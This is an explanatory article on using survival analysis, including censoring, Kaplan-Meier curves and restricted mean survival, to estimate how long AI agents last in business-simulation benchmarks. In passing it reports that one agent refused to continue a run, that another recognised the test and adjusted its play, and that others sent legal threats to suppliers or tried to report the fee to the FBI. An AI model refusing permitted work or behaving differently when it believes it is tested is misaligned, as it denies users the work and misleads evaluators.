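# Estimating AI agents' time to failure from cut-off runs and small samples

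## Time to failure and what a cut-off run tells us

Survival analysis is the branch of statistics that deals with the time until an event, such as a patient's death or a lamp burning out. Prinja, Gupta and Verma (2010), in *Censoring in Clinical Trials*, trace it to the weekly bills of mortality that John Graunt studied in seventeenth-century London. Insurers later used the same reasoning to set premiums for ships and lives, and engineers use it to estimate how long machine parts last. Since 2025 researchers have also applied it to AI agents, which are language models that work in a loop, taking an action, seeing the result and choosing the next, sometimes for hours. An evaluator gives an agent a long task, such as managing a simulated business, and wants to know how long the agent runs before it fails.

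Evaluators usually stop some runs before the agent fails. A run stopped this way gives only a lower bound on its failure time, so we can't estimate time to failure by simply averaging the run lengths. Most of the statistics below are ways to use that bound properly.

### Runs, failure events and cutoffs

A run is one attempt by an agent, from its start until it fails, finishes or meets a stopping rule. The failure event is the observable event that a study counts as failure, and it needs a precise definition. The textbook chapter *Statistical Methods in Survival Analysis* notes that failure is easier to define for a light bulb than for a sock, and agents are more like socks in this respect. In the vending-machine simulation in *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), an agent starts with 500 dollars and pays a fee of 2 dollars a day. An agent that never bought or sold anything could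 pay that fee for 250 days, so defining failure as bankruptcy or as the last sale can give very different failure times for the same run.

The cutoff is the point at which the evaluator's rules end a run. Three kinds are common:

- A budget ends the run once the agent has used up a set amount of money or tokens (the word fragments in which language models read and write, and by which providers charge).
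- A message cap ends it after a set number of exchanges. Backlund and Petersson allow 2,000 messages, and end a run early if the agent cannot pay its fee for ten days in a row.
- A fixed simulation length ends it on a set date in the simulated world. Chen, Narasimhan and Liu (2026), in *CEO-Bench*, have agents run a software start-up for 500 simulated days, with bankruptcy as the failure event.

The kind of cutoff matters because cutoffs can be set in different units, such as messages or simulated days. Two agents that both stop at message 2,000 may have reached different simulated days because one used more messages per day. An analyst has to choose one unit and use it for all failure times.

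A run that reaches its cutoff without failing is right-censored, meaning its failure time lies somewhere after the cutoff. In *Time-to-Inconsistency*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025) define failure as a model's first wrong answer under hostile questioning, and they treat a conversation still correct after eight turns as censored at turn eight. The record of each run therefore needs a time and a flag for whether that time marks a failure or a cutoff. The sum of these times over all runs, both failed and cut off, is the exposure, the total time during which the evaluator was watching for a failure.

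### Survival curve, hazard and half-life

T is the failure time of a run. The survival curve S(t) = P(T > t) is the probability that a run has not failed by time t. It starts at 1 and never rises. The density of T is f(t), so the probability that a run fails between t and t + dt is about f(t) × dt when dt is small.

The hazard h(t) is the rate of failure at time t among runs that have not yet failed, so h(t) = f(t) / S(t). *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook from the US standards institute NIST, compares it to a speedometer reading, which gives the rate at one instant and may change the next. When time is counted in steps, such as the turns in Li and colleagues' conversations, the hazard is the chance of failing at a step after surviving the earlier ones, and the survival curve is the product of the chances of not failing at each step so far. A hazard of 5% per turn leaves 0.95⁸,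 or 66%, of conversations intact after eight turns.

The simplest assumption about the hazard is that it never changes. If it has the constant value λ, then

S(t) = e^(−λt), f(t) = λe^(−λt), and the mean lifetime is 1/λ.

If an agent has a constant hazard, its risk of failure does not change with how long it has been running. An agent that has survived 400 days is as likely to fail in the next ten days as it was in its first ten. Under this assumption, the half-life is the time by which half of runs have failed. Setting the survival probability e^(−λt) to one half gives a half-life of ln 2 / λ, or about 0.69 times the mean lifetime. The half-life is shorter than the mean because a few very long runs raise the mean.

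An agent's hazard is not necessarily constant. NIST describes a "bathtub" pattern typical of manufactured goods, in which the failure rate starts high and falls, stays roughly flat for a long stretch, then rises as the goods wear out. A constant hazard fits only the flat stretch. An analyst who does not want to assume a shape for the hazard can use the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which builds the survival curve directly from failures and cut-off runs.

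### What each run contributes

The likelihood is, loosely, the probability of getting the observed results, treated as a function of the unknown hazard. The best-supported hazard is the value that makes the likelihood largest.

A run that fails at time t contributes the density f(t) to the likelihood. A run cut off at time c shows only that T exceeds c, so it contributes the probability of that, S(c). If the runs are independent, the likelihood is the product of these terms.

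Now put in the constant hazard. Each failed run gives λe^(−λt) and each cut-off run gives e^(−λc). Every run therefore supplies an exponential factor for the time it lasted, and each failure supplies one further factor λ. With r failures and total exposure E, the product collapses to

L(λ) = λ^r × e^(−λE), so that ln L(λ) = r ln λ − λE.

The slope of the logarithm is r/λ − E. It reaches zero at λ = r/E, which gives the estimates

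mean lifetime = E / r, and half-life = ln 2 × E / r.

The mean time to failure can be estimated as total exposure divided by the number of failures, where a cut-off run adds its time to the exposure but adds no failure. The National Research Council's *Reliability Metrics* (2015) describes this ratio as the customary estimate of the mean time between failures for US defence systems.

A data set from the NIST handbook shows how to calculate the mean time to failure and how much the result depends on assuming a constant hazard. Twenty components were tested. Ten failed, at times between 54 and 386 hours, and the other ten were still working when the test ended at 500 hours. The failed components ran for 2,771 hours in total and the survivors for 5,000, so the constant-hazard mean is 7,771 / 10, or 777 hours, and the half-life is 539 hours. NIST fits a Weibull curve, which also allows the hazard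 to rise or fall steadily. In its fit the hazard rises, and the implied mean is about 541 hours.

The Weibull model scores only slightly better than the constant-hazard model on Akaike's information criterion, which penalises extra parameters. The Weibull gets 154.3 and the constant hazard 155.1, where lower is better. Even with ten failures, more than most long agent evaluations produce, the two models give plausible estimates of the mean time to failure that differ by more than 200 hours. They differ this much because both means depend heavily on what happens after hour 500, and no component was observed beyond that point.

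The formula also gives no finite estimate of mean lifetime when no run fails, because it then divides by zero. In CEO-Bench, for example, Qwen 3.7 Max, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi K2.6 each completed all three of their runs, with 1,500 days of exposure per model, without going bankrupt.

### Mistaken treatments of cut-off runs

*Ignoring Censoring*, a paper on teaching the subject, reports that students asked to estimate a survival time from censored data usually propose one of three naive methods, all of them biased. People evaluating agents may be tempted to use similar methods, and a made-up example shows the resulting bias. Suppose an agent has a constant hazard and a true mean lifetime of 400 days, and each run is stopped at day 500 if the agent hasn't failed by then.

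The probability of reaching the cutoff is e^(−500/400), or 0.287. Out of 1,000 runs, about 713 fail and 287 are still going on day 500. The failed runs total about 142,000 days of exposure and the cut-off runs about 143,000.

If we drop the cut-off runs and average only the runs that ended in failure, we get 142,000 / 713, or about 199 days, which is half the true figure. The average is too low because it leaves out the runs that lasted longest. Collecting more runs does not help, because the average would still be about 199 days with a million runs.

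**Recording the cutoff as the failure time** keeps all the runs but counts the 287 cut-off runs as failures on day 500. The average becomes 285,000 / 1,000, or about 285 days. *Survival-LCS*, a paper on predicting survival times with machine-learned rules, lists this treatment of censored cases as a source of bias. The result is a good estimate of the restricted mean survival time, which is the average failure-free time up to a stated limit (here 500 days) and equals the area under the survival curve up to that limit. Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, report the restricted mean survival time for agents observed over 20 steps. It is a mistake to leave out the limit and present 285 days as how long the agent lasts.

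**Reporting only the share that failed** gives 71%, which is a fair estimate of the chance of failing within 500 days but depends on the cutoff. For the same agent, the share would be 22% in a 100-day simulation and 92% in a 1,000-day one. The share also doesn't show when the failures happened. Grok 4.20 and GLM 5.1 each went bankrupt in all three of their CEO-Bench runs, but Grok lasted 36 days on average and GLM 156. *Survival Analysis Part I* (Clark, Bradburn and colleagues, 2003) makes the same criticism of relapse rates in a lung cancer trial, which don't account for how long patients stayed in remission before relapsing.

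The censored estimate divides total exposure by the number of failures, 285,000 / 713, and recovers 400 days. This works in large samples, but with only a handful of runs the estimate can be much too high or much too low.

The biases do more harm when an evaluator compares agents. Take a second agent that is ten times as durable, with a true mean lifetime of 4,000 days, and keep the cutoff at 500:

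| Treatment | True mean 400 days | True mean 4,000 days |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the cut-off runs | 199 days | 245 days |
| Record the cutoff as the failure time | 285 days | 470 days |
| Report the share that failed | 71% | 12% |
| Divide exposure by failures | 400 days | 4,000 days |

Dropping the cut-off runs shrinks a tenfold difference to 23%. With a constant hazard, that method can never give an average above 250 days, half the cutoff, however reliable the agent is. Recording the cutoff as the failure time limits the average to 500 days. Both methods therefore underestimate the most reliable agents most. The share of runs that failed clearly separates the two agents, and with a common cutoff and a constant hazard one could even calculate the mean from it, but a reader who sees only "12%" can't tell that the test lasted 500 days.

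### Independent censoring

Giving a cut-off run the term S(c) assumes that we learn nothing from the cutoff except that the run lasted until c. This assumption, called independent censoring, means that runs cut off at a given time were as likely to fail next as runs that continued. Clark and colleagues describe it for patients lost to follow-up, who should be as likely to have a later event as those who remain in the study.

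CEO-Bench's 500-day limit meets the condition because Chen and colleagues fixed it in advance and it is the same for every run. An agent that is doing badly therefore cannot make the cut-off come earlier.

A token budget can break the assumption that a cut-off run is as likely to survive as any other run of the same age. An agent that is starting to mismanage the business may reread old e-mails, repeat failed orders and use three times as many tokens per simulated day as a healthy run. It will then exhaust its budget early, perhaps on day 150, just when bankruptcy is near. The evaluator records a run cut off at day 150, and the formula treats it as an average survivor of that age. The failure count in the denominator is then too low, so the estimated mean time to failure is too long. Clark and colleagues describe the same problem in medical trials, when a patient withdraws because of a worsening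 condition. If the analyst measured failure times in tokens instead of days, every run would have the same cutoff and the problem would disappear, although the estimate would then be a lifetime in tokens.

We cannot tell from the recorded times whether the condition holds. Prinja and colleagues note that without this assumption the data do not determine the distribution of survival times, so we have to justify the assumption from knowledge of how the stopping rule works. They also write that under independent censoring, removing censored individuals leaves the estimate unbiased. That is true if removal means no longer counting a run as at risk after its cutoff, as the Kaplan–Meier method does, but not if it means deleting the run from the data. In the 400-day example the cutoff is independent, and deletion still gave an estimate of 199.

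### Why long runs are few

Short tests can be repeated many more times than long simulations. Bogdanov and colleagues collected 84,540 runs of at most 20 steps each. Backlund and Petersson ran Vending-Bench only five times per model, and most runs used around 25 million tokens and took five to ten hours. In *CEO Arena* (2026), companies led by agents compete in a market for 500 days. Its 424 company histories used 8.25 billion tokens, or about 19 million each, and Chen and colleagues made three runs per model. The best run of Claude Fable 5 cost $265 in provider fees, and the best run of Claude Opus 4.8 cost $348. At those prices, a hundred runs would cost roughly $27,000 for Fable 5 and $35,000 for Opus 4.8.

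The precision of a lifetime estimate depends on the number of failures, so small samples are a bigger problem than the number of runs suggests. According to NIST, a test in which 5 of 10 units fail is more informative than one in which 2 of 1,000 fail, and estimates of this kind can be heavily biased when there are fewer than five failures. Three runs can produce at most three failures, so any interval around the half-life will be wide. Estimates for better agents are even less precise, because those agents fail less often before the cutoff. The agent with a true mean lifetime of 4,000 days would complete three 500-day runs without failing 69% of the time.

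## Vending-Bench: runs stopped after a fixed number of messages

In the first version of Vending-Bench, Backlund and Petersson capped each run at 2,000 messages but reported how long agents lasted in simulated days. Each use of a tool moves the simulated clock forward by 5 minutes, 25 minutes, 75 minutes or 5 hours, except that one tool skips to the next morning. An agent that sends a lot of e-mail and keeps checking its stock therefore gets through fewer days per thousand messages than one that mostly waits.

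The results are from February 2025, and the models are long out of date. Each model had five runs. For comparison, one person with no prior knowledge of the task did the same job for five hours through a chat interface.

### The last day with a sale

Backlund and Petersson measured how long an agent kept its business going as the number of days until it stopped making sales. Counting only bankruptcies would have missed some breakdowns. In a side experiment, they removed the daily fee so that GPT-4o mini could no longer go bankrupt by doing nothing. It sold no more than before, apparently because it got stuck repeatedly waiting for the next day.

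The table gives their averages, sorted by the day sales stopped. An agent could see only the most recent 30,000 tokens of its history, and the last column gives the day that memory filled up.

| Agent | Days until sales stop | Share of run until sales stop | Days until memory is full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 102 | 82.2% | 51 |
| o3-mini | 86 | 80.3% | 52 |
| GPT-4o mini | 71 | 73.2% | 57 |
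| Human | 67 | 100.0% | – |
| GPT-4o | 65 | 50.3% | 50 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 50 | 55.7% | 47 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 35 | 43.8% | 33 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 25 | 15.8% | 111 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 15 | 42.4% | 9 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 8 | 12.9% | 32 |

The human's 67 days is a right-censored observation. The 100% beside it means that the person was still selling when the five hours ran out, so their last sale would have come after day 67. Nothing in the data suggests that the human would have failed before GPT-4o mini, whose sales stopped, on average, about three quarters of the way through its runs. Treating the 67 days as a complete lifetime would nevertheless rank the human fourth, behind GPT-4o mini. When asked, the person thought bankruptcy very unlikely however often they repeated the task.

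The same problem affects the models' averages. Suppose one agent makes its last sale on day 110 and then does nothing useful until it reaches the 2,000-message cap on day 150. Another agent makes a sale on day 110 and reaches the cap that evening. Both have a last-sale date of day 110, but the first business had failed, while the second was healthy when the cap stopped it. To tell them apart, we need to know the day each run ended and preferably why.

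The percentage column uses the end dates, but it gives only an average, from which we can't recover the figures for individual runs. It also isn't clear how the authors calculated that average. Sonnet and o3-mini each had at least one run without a sale. If such a run counts as 0%, the average of the five runs can be at most 80%, even if the other four sold until the end. The published figures are higher, at 82.2% and 80.3%. The authors may have divided the average last-sale day by the average run length, in which case a Sonnet run lasted about 124 days on average. Or they may have left out the runs without sales, in which case Sonnet's 102 days may be an average over four runs.

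Backlund and Petersson conclude from this column that all models eventually stagnate on average, but a single run in which sales stopped early is enough to bring an average below 100%. They also say that in Sonnet's best run the model found a winning strategy and stuck to it throughout. That run was very probably still making sales when it reached the cap. If so, at least one of the numbers behind Sonnet's 102 days is a lower bound, and the average underestimates the time to the last sale by an unknown amount. Censoring hardly matters for Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose sales stopped about an eighth of the way through.

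With so few runs, an average can also be unlike any of them, as with Gemini 1.5 Flash's average of 15 days. Four of its five runs failed within a few days without making any sales, and the fifth achieved a high net worth.

A further difficulty with using the last sale as the failure event is that we can identify it only afterwards. In one run, Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote at message 245 that its business had failed. More than 800 messages later, it inferred from the date on an old e-mail that its goods had arrived, restocked the machine and made some sales. With a cap of 1,000 messages, we would have recorded this run as a failure.

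An analyst could avoid most of this with a rule such as "a run fails on the first of ten consecutive days without a sale". A run that reaches its cutoff after four days without a sale would count as censored, because the gap might have ended on the fifth. The analyst also has to decide whether a later recovery cancels the failure. In a time-to-first-failure analysis it does not, so the Gemini run fails at the start of its long gap.

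### The Kaplan–Meier estimate for five runs

The Kaplan–Meier estimator works from a list of failure and cutoff times. Backlund and Petersson did not publish one, so the five runs here are invented. Three fail, on days 18, 60 and 110. The other two reach the message cap on days 90 and 130, while still selling.

The estimated curve starts at 1 and changes only on days when a run fails. On each of those days, count the runs at risk, which are the ones that have neither failed nor reached their cutoff beforehand. Then multiply the curve by the fraction of them that get through the day:

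S(t) = product of (1 − dᵢ/nᵢ) over all failure days tᵢ up to t,

where nᵢ is the number of runs at risk on day tᵢ and dᵢ is the number that fail.

| Day | What happens | Runs at risk | Fraction that get through | S(t) afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | A run fails | 5 | 4/5 | 0.8 |
| 60 | A run fails | 4 | 3/4 | 0.6 |
| 90 | A run reaches its cutoff | 3 | 3/3 | 0.6 |
| 110 | A run fails | 2 | 1/2 | 0.3 |
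| 130 | The last run reaches its cutoff | 1 | 1/1 | 0.3 |

The curve stays at 0.6 on day 90 because the run was cut off and did not fail. But the cutoff reduces the number of runs at risk from three to two, so the failure on day 110 lowers the curve by half instead of by a third.

The estimate of 0.3 after day 110 is reasonable because it is the average of two possible outcomes for the run that stopped on day 90. If that run had failed before day 110, one run in five would have lasted beyond day 110, and the curve would stand at 0.2. If it had lasted longer, the curve would stand at 0.4. The estimator weights these outcomes equally because, of the two runs still under observation on day 110, one failed and one did not.

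The curve first falls to one half or lower on day 110, so the estimated median lifetime is 110 days. There is no estimate beyond day 130, where the curve ends at 0.3. We can't tell from the data whether the remaining 30% would fail in the following week or continue for years.

The simple average of the five recorded last-sale days is (18 + 60 + 90 + 110 + 130) / 5 = 81.6. This average ignores why each run ended, so it treats both healthy businesses as failures. The restricted mean survival time up to day 130, which is the area under the Kaplan–Meier curve, is 87.6 days. With a constant hazard, the mean lifetime is 408 / 3 = 136 days. Most of the difference between 87.6 and 136 comes from what the constant hazard implies about the time after day 130, for which we have no data.

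Changing one date can shift these figures substantially. If the first cutoff had come on day 115 instead of day 90, three runs would have been at risk on day 110, and the curve would have ended at 0.4. Because the curve is based on only five runs, the interval around it is also wide.

The Kaplan–Meier estimator is useful here because the message cap stops runs on different simulated days. The method can handle these staggered cutoffs as long as the censoring is independent. If every run had the same cutoff, no run would drop out earlier except by failing, and the Kaplan–Meier curve would just be the share of runs that had not yet failed.

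### A cap on a different clock

Every run has the same cap of 2,000 messages, which is as harmless as a fixed end date if time to failure is measured in messages. The cutoff in simulated days, however, depends on what the agent does.

The range was large. Sonnet's shortest run covered about 18 simulated days in 1,076 messages, or 60 messages a day, and at that rate the cap would arrive around day 33. The longest o3-mini run reached day 222, at no more than 9 messages a day. (It is not obvious why the short Sonnet run ended where it did. It was well below the cap, and no Sonnet run finished with a net worth under $476. An analyst would have to know whether an evaluator's rule or the agent's own conduct ended it.)

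The censoring is independent only if an agent's message rate is unrelated to its risk of failure. The published traces suggest several connections, some linking a higher message rate to a higher risk and others to a lower one.

Some agents in trouble used many messages. In that short Sonnet run, the model failed to stock its machine, decided to close the business and tried to report the daily fee to the FBI as a cybercrime. Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote to a supplier every day, threatening legal action with ever shorter deadlines. Such runs reach the message cap after fewer simulated days, just as they would reach a token budget sooner, so the estimated survival curve is too high.

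Other agents used very few messages per day. o3-mini had periods when it only waited for the next day, without restocking or writing to suppliers, and an agent that does this covers many days before it reaches message 2,000. An active agent with a healthy business is therefore cut off after fewer days than an inactive one, which makes the curve too low.

An agent can break down in a way that stops simulated time, which advances only when the agent uses a tool. In its worst run, o3-mini began typing its tool calls as ordinary text, which had no effect, and continued for about 1,300 messages until the cap ended the run. If an agent breaks down like this on a day when it has already made a sale, its last sale falls on the last day of the run, so the share of the run until sales stop is 100%. The breakdown is then recorded the same way as a healthy business that ran out of messages.

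Even without such episodes, measuring time in simulated days instead of messages can cause bias. Suppose a run would fail after M messages and the agent uses r messages per simulated day. The failure day is then M / r and the cutoff day is 2,000 / r. A higher r makes both days earlier, so runs that are cut off on an early day are at higher risk of failure per day than the runs that continue, even if M and r are independent.

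An invented example shows how large the error can be. Half of all runs use 10 messages a day and half use 40, and every run has the same constant hazard per message, with a mean lifetime of 2,000 messages. The slow-messaging runs have a mean lifetime of 200 days and reach the 2,000-message cap on day 200. The fast-messaging runs have a mean lifetime of 50 days and reach it on day 50. Without a cap, 37% of all runs would last beyond day 100, but a Kaplan–Meier curve from any large number of capped runs gives 45%. The curve is right up to day 50, when it is at 57%. After that, only slow-messaging runs are left to observe, and the estimator treats the capped fast-messaging runs as if they would have failed at the same low daily rate. On day 200 the estimate is 27% and the true figure is 19%.

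If the risk instead followed the simulated calendar, fast and slow runs would have the same hazard per day, so the cutoff days would be unrelated to the failure days and there would be no bias. We don't know which description fits Vending-Bench better. Backlund and Petersson report that breakdowns usually began when an agent tried to restock before a delivery had arrived. This suggests that each order carries a risk, and the number of orders doesn't exactly follow either the message count or the simulated calendar.

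Health economists met this problem in the 1990s, when they wanted to estimate the cost of treating a patient from diagnosis to death. Many patients were still alive when the studies ended, so their final costs were unknown. Several researchers proposed treating accumulated cost like a survival time and applying Kaplan–Meier to it. In *On the use of survival analysis techniques to estimate medical care costs*, Etzioni, Feuer and colleagues (1999) showed why this goes wrong. They simulated 1,000 patients with survival times spread evenly between 1 and 60 months and censoring times drawn independently from the same range. Half of the patients cost $1 a month and half cost $10. The Kaplan–Meier curve was excellent for survival time but substantially overestimated costs.

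The censoring was random in time, but a patient with a low bill at censoring probably had the lower monthly rate, and so would have had a low bill at death as well. The correlation between cost at censoring and cost at death was 0.56. When the two monthly rates were $1 and $2, the correlation fell to 0.25 and the bias was slight. Lin (2000) rejects the standard methods because of this correlation, which exists even when censoring is random. Statisticians call this induced informative censoring, because changing the scale from time to cost creates the dependence. In Vending-Bench, messages correspond to months and simulated days correspond to dollars.

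The size of this bias varies in practice. Etzioni and colleagues also randomly censored about 39% of the records of 600 patients with ovarian cancer whose full costs were known. The Kaplan–Meier estimates were again too high, but by less than they had expected, probably because these patients ran up costs at similar rates. *A Tutorial on Net Benefit Regression for Real-World Cost-Effectiveness Analysis* quotes a rule of thumb from the statistician Lagakos that the bias is very small when there is little censoring and can be substantial when there is a lot. By that rule, the bias should be very small for the weaker Vending-Bench models, since most of their runs seem to have stopped selling long before the cap, but it could be substantial for Sonnet and o3-mini.

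The economists dealt with this by doing the survival analysis on the scale where the censoring is independent and bringing in the other scale afterwards. One of the estimators that Etzioni and colleagues review multiplies the probability of surviving to each month by the average cost of that month among patients still alive, then sums the results. For Vending-Bench, we would take blocks of, say, 100 messages, multiply the probability that a run is still going by the average number of simulated days such runs cover in the block, and sum up to message 2,000. Since every run has the same message cap, the sum equals the average number of simulated days until the agent fails or reaches the cap.

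If Sonnet's 102 days is an average over all five runs, it estimates how many simulated days of business the model completes in 2,000 messages. That could be useful to someone who pays by the message. But the figure depends on pace as well as durability, so an agent could raise it by doing less each day.

### The correlation with full memory

Backlund and Petersson also used the last-sale dates to test whether agents break down because their memory fills up, since language models often do worse as their input grows. Across the nine models, the correlation between the average day sales stopped and the average day memory became full was only 0.167. They concluded that growing input alone does not explain the decline.

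This correlation depends almost entirely on one row of the table. Gemini 2.0 Pro stopped selling on day 25, but its memory didn't fill up until day 111. Without it, the correlation among the other eight models is 0.81. The row probably comes from a single run, because its mean and minimum net worth are both $273.70 and its mean and minimum sales are both 118 units. Five runs could produce those figures only if all five had the same net worth and sales.

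However, a correlation of 0.81 would not show that full memory causes failure. An agent that reads and writes a lot each day fills its memory and reaches the message cap in few simulated days. If it is still selling when it reaches the cap, the table lists that day as its last-sale date. The two columns would therefore tend to rise and fall together even if memory had no effect.

Censoring also affects the individual comparisons. Sonnet's sales stopped an average of 51 days after its memory filled. Some of its runs were probably still selling at the end, which would make the real gap longer and strengthen the paper's argument. But three of the Gemini models stopped selling, on average, within a week of their memory filling.

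A better test would use the individual runs. It would split each run's exposure at the moment memory fills up, then divide the number of failures before and after that moment by the total exposure in each period. If full memory causes failures, the failure rate should be clearly higher afterwards. A run cut off while still selling would add to the exposure but not count as a failure. With five runs per model, the comparison would only be worth making across all the models together, and even then differences in ability between agents would make the result harder to interpret.

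### A fixed simulated year

Andon Labs, the company Backlund and Petersson founded, removed the message cap in the current version of the benchmark, *Vending-Bench 2*. Every agent now has one simulated year, and only bankruptcy still ends a run early. A full year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. If messages were spread evenly over the year, the old cap would have stopped a 6,000-message run around day 122 and a 3,000-message run around day 243.

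An agent that does more each day no longer gets less simulated time, and the censoring is independent, as it is in CEO-Bench. The design does need a way to handle an agent that stops using tools, because if time still moves only when the agent acts, its run would never reach the end of the year.

Andon Labs made the simulation harder at the same time. Some suppliers try to cheat the agent, deliveries arrive late, trusted suppliers go out of business and customers demand refunds. The score is now the bank balance at the end of the year. Andon Labs publishes each model's average over five runs, and GPT-6 Astra leads with $15,515, ahead of Claude Opus 5 with $11,182. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), a post from 24 September, adds three models with six runs each. GPT-6 Sol averaged $14,428, Grok 4.7 $10,537 and Claude Opus 5.5 $9,235. One simulated year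 costs $104 in provider fees with GPT-6 Sol and $810 with GPT-6 Astra, so five runs of Astra cost about $4,000.

I would add the newest result to these. A strong model did poorly, which shows that the balance and the risk of failure are separate.

The Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) reported in mid-November that Claude Fable 5.2 ranked 12th. The model recognised the test, recalled details from the Vending-Bench paper and suspected that a supplier's closure was a trap. It placed only small orders, so it missed the wholesale prices. Small orders earn less but also risk little cash, so a low balance here need not mean that the agent was close to bankruptcy.

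The balance has a clear advantage over survival as a score because it still separates the best models. Epoch AI, a research group that republishes the leaderboard, cites an estimate by Andon Labs that a good human strategy could make roughly $63,000 in the year, which leaves room for higher balances. If all five runs of several models reach day 365, each model's survival curve is a flat line at 1, and the data give no way to rank these models by durability.

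With a looser definition of failure, such as the first ten days in a row without a sale, more of the same runs would count as failures. This might not help much with the top models, since Andon Labs finds that they use tools at a steady rate all year.

For weaker models, failure dates exist, but the score leaves them out. Grok 4.3 started with $500 and finished with an average of $35, so several of its runs may well have gone bankrupt. An agent that runs out of money in March and one that runs out in December both add almost nothing to the average, although the second kept its business going nine months longer.

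## CEO-Bench: survival curves from three runs of fixed length

CEO-Bench, like Vending-Bench 2, has a fixed simulated end date, but Chen and colleagues also publish how often each agent went bankrupt and how many days its runs lasted. The agent manages a simulated software subscription company that starts with a million dollars and no customers. It sets prices, buys advertising, pays for product development and negotiates with business customers. If the cash balance ever falls below zero, the company goes bankrupt and the run ends. Otherwise the run ends on day 500.

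CEO-Bench gives each agent 500 simulated days and lets it take as many turns as it likes in each simulated week. According to an interim results table in 金融界's *AI老板500天模拟经营* (2026), GLM 5.1 took 51.5 turns a week on average and Qwen 3.7 Max took 6.1. If the benchmark had capped messages instead of days, GLM would have got through about an eighth as many simulated days as Qwen.

Chen and colleagues planned three runs per model. The table below compares the interim results from June 2026 with those in the July version of their paper.

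| Model | Bankruptcies, June | Mean survival days ± standard deviation, June | Bankruptcies, July | Mean survival days, July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 of 2 | 500.0 ± 0.0 | 1 of 3 | 461.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | – | 2 of 3 | about 294 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 0 of 3 | 500.0 ± 0.0 | 0 of 3 | 500.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 of 3 | 343.0 ± 110.0 | 0 of 3 | 500.0 |
| GLM 5.1 | 3 of 3 | 214.7 ± 91.1 | 3 of 3 | 156 |
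| Grok 4.20 | 3 of 3 | 28.3 ± 8.5 | 3 of 3 | 36 |

The June and July sets probably differ by more than chance, so we can't simply pool them. In June, the best runs of three models beat a rule-based program that doesn't use a language model, but in July no model beat it.

Fable 5 has only two runs in the June table. The Decoder's *Only three AI models finished above starting capital* reports that a third run was aborted because the model refused to continue, and that some requests in the other two went to Claude Opus 4.8. Leaving out the aborted run is the first mistake described earlier, which is to delete a run that ended without the failure event. Treating it as censored would be better, but only if runs that end in refusal are no more likely to be heading for bankruptcy than the others. Someone who wants to know how long an agent will keep running a company might reasonably count the refusal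 as a failure.

### Recovering the failure days

With so few runs, we can work out some of the failure days from the averages. Fable 5's July mean of 461.7 days over three runs gives a total of 1,385 days. Two runs lasted the full 500 days, so the third went bankrupt on day 385. For GPT-5.6 Sol, one run lasted 500 days and the other two lasted about 382 days together, so those two went bankrupt, on average, around day 191. The mean gives only the sum of the two failure days, so we need the standard deviation to work out how far apart they were.

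This arithmetic works only if the summary figures describe the same runs, and in the June table they sometimes don't. Kimi K2.6 had one bankruptcy and a mean of 343.0 days, which would put the bankruptcy on day 29. But runs of 500, 500 and 29 days have a standard deviation of at least 222, and the table lists 110.0. The standard deviations for Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro are also too small to fit their means and longest runs. Chen and colleagues released the full record of every run, so an analyst can look up the failure days instead of inferring them.

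### What "mean survival days" measures

To calculate mean survival days, Chen and colleagues count a run that reaches day 500 as 500 days. The result is a valid estimate of the restricted mean survival time up to day 500, the area under the Kaplan–Meier curve. Fable 5's curve stays at 1 for 385 days and then at two thirds for the remaining 115:

385 × 1 + 115 × 2/3 = 461.7 days.

This figure is only a lower bound on the mean lifetime, because two of the three runs were still going when they were cut off. If both had lasted until day 1,000, the mean lifetime would be 795 days. For Grok 4.20, 36 days is the actual mean lifetime, since all three runs failed. The same column therefore contains mean lifetimes for the weakest agents and lower bounds for the strongest.

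The cash balances suggest that some of the survivors were close to failing. GLM 5.2 is another model with 500.0 ± 0.0 in the June table. Its best run finished with $91,371 after losing an average of about $1,817 a day. At that rate it would have run out of money about 50 days later, and its other two runs ended with no more cash. Qwen's best June run finished with $417,918, enough for about another 359 days at its average rate of loss. Assuming a constant rate of loss is crude for a company whose income and spending vary, but these estimates are a good reason to doubt that the risk of bankruptcy would be as low after day 500 as it was before.

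The figure after the ± sign is the standard deviation between runs, which is easy to mistake for the uncertainty of the mean. For Fable 5's three July runs, the standard deviation, calculated with n − 1, is 66 days, so the standard error of the mean is 66/√3, or 38 days. The 95% t interval for the mean is 297 to 627 days, although a mean restricted to 500 days cannot exceed 500.

When every run reaches the cutoff, the standard deviation is zero, so "500.0 ± 0.0" describes three censored runs and does not measure how reliably the agent survives. An agent with a 20% chance of bankruptcy in each run would still produce this entry 51% of the time (0.8³ = 0.512). Five models had 500.0 ± 0.0 in June, and four of them had at least one bankruptcy in July. Changes to the benchmark may account for some of these bankruptcies, but a result like this is unsurprising with only three runs per model.

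### The Kaplan–Meier curve when all cutoffs coincide

All the July runs in the table above ended either in bankruptcy or on day 500. With a common cutoff like this, the Kaplan–Meier curve is just the share of runs still going, because the top of each fraction in the product cancels the bottom of the next. For GPT-5.6 Sol, if its two bankruptcies came on different days, the curve after the second one is

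S(t) = 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3.

With three runs the curve can take only four values: 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1.

The standard way to put an interval around a Kaplan–Meier curve is Greenwood's formula for its variance:

Var[S(t)] ≈ S(t)² × sum of dᵢ / (nᵢ(nᵢ − dᵢ)) over all failure days tᵢ up to t,

where nᵢ is again the number of runs at risk on day tᵢ and dᵢ the number that fail. The 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 times the square root of this variance. With a common cutoff the sum also simplifies, and the formula becomes S(1 − S)/n, the ordinary variance of a proportion from n runs.

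If no run fails, the sum in Greenwood's formula has no terms, so the variance is zero. Qwen's interval therefore runs from 1 to 1, which wrongly implies that three runs are enough to rule out bankruptcy. The variance is calculated from the estimated survival S, so S(1 − S)/n is also zero for Grok, whose estimate is 0.

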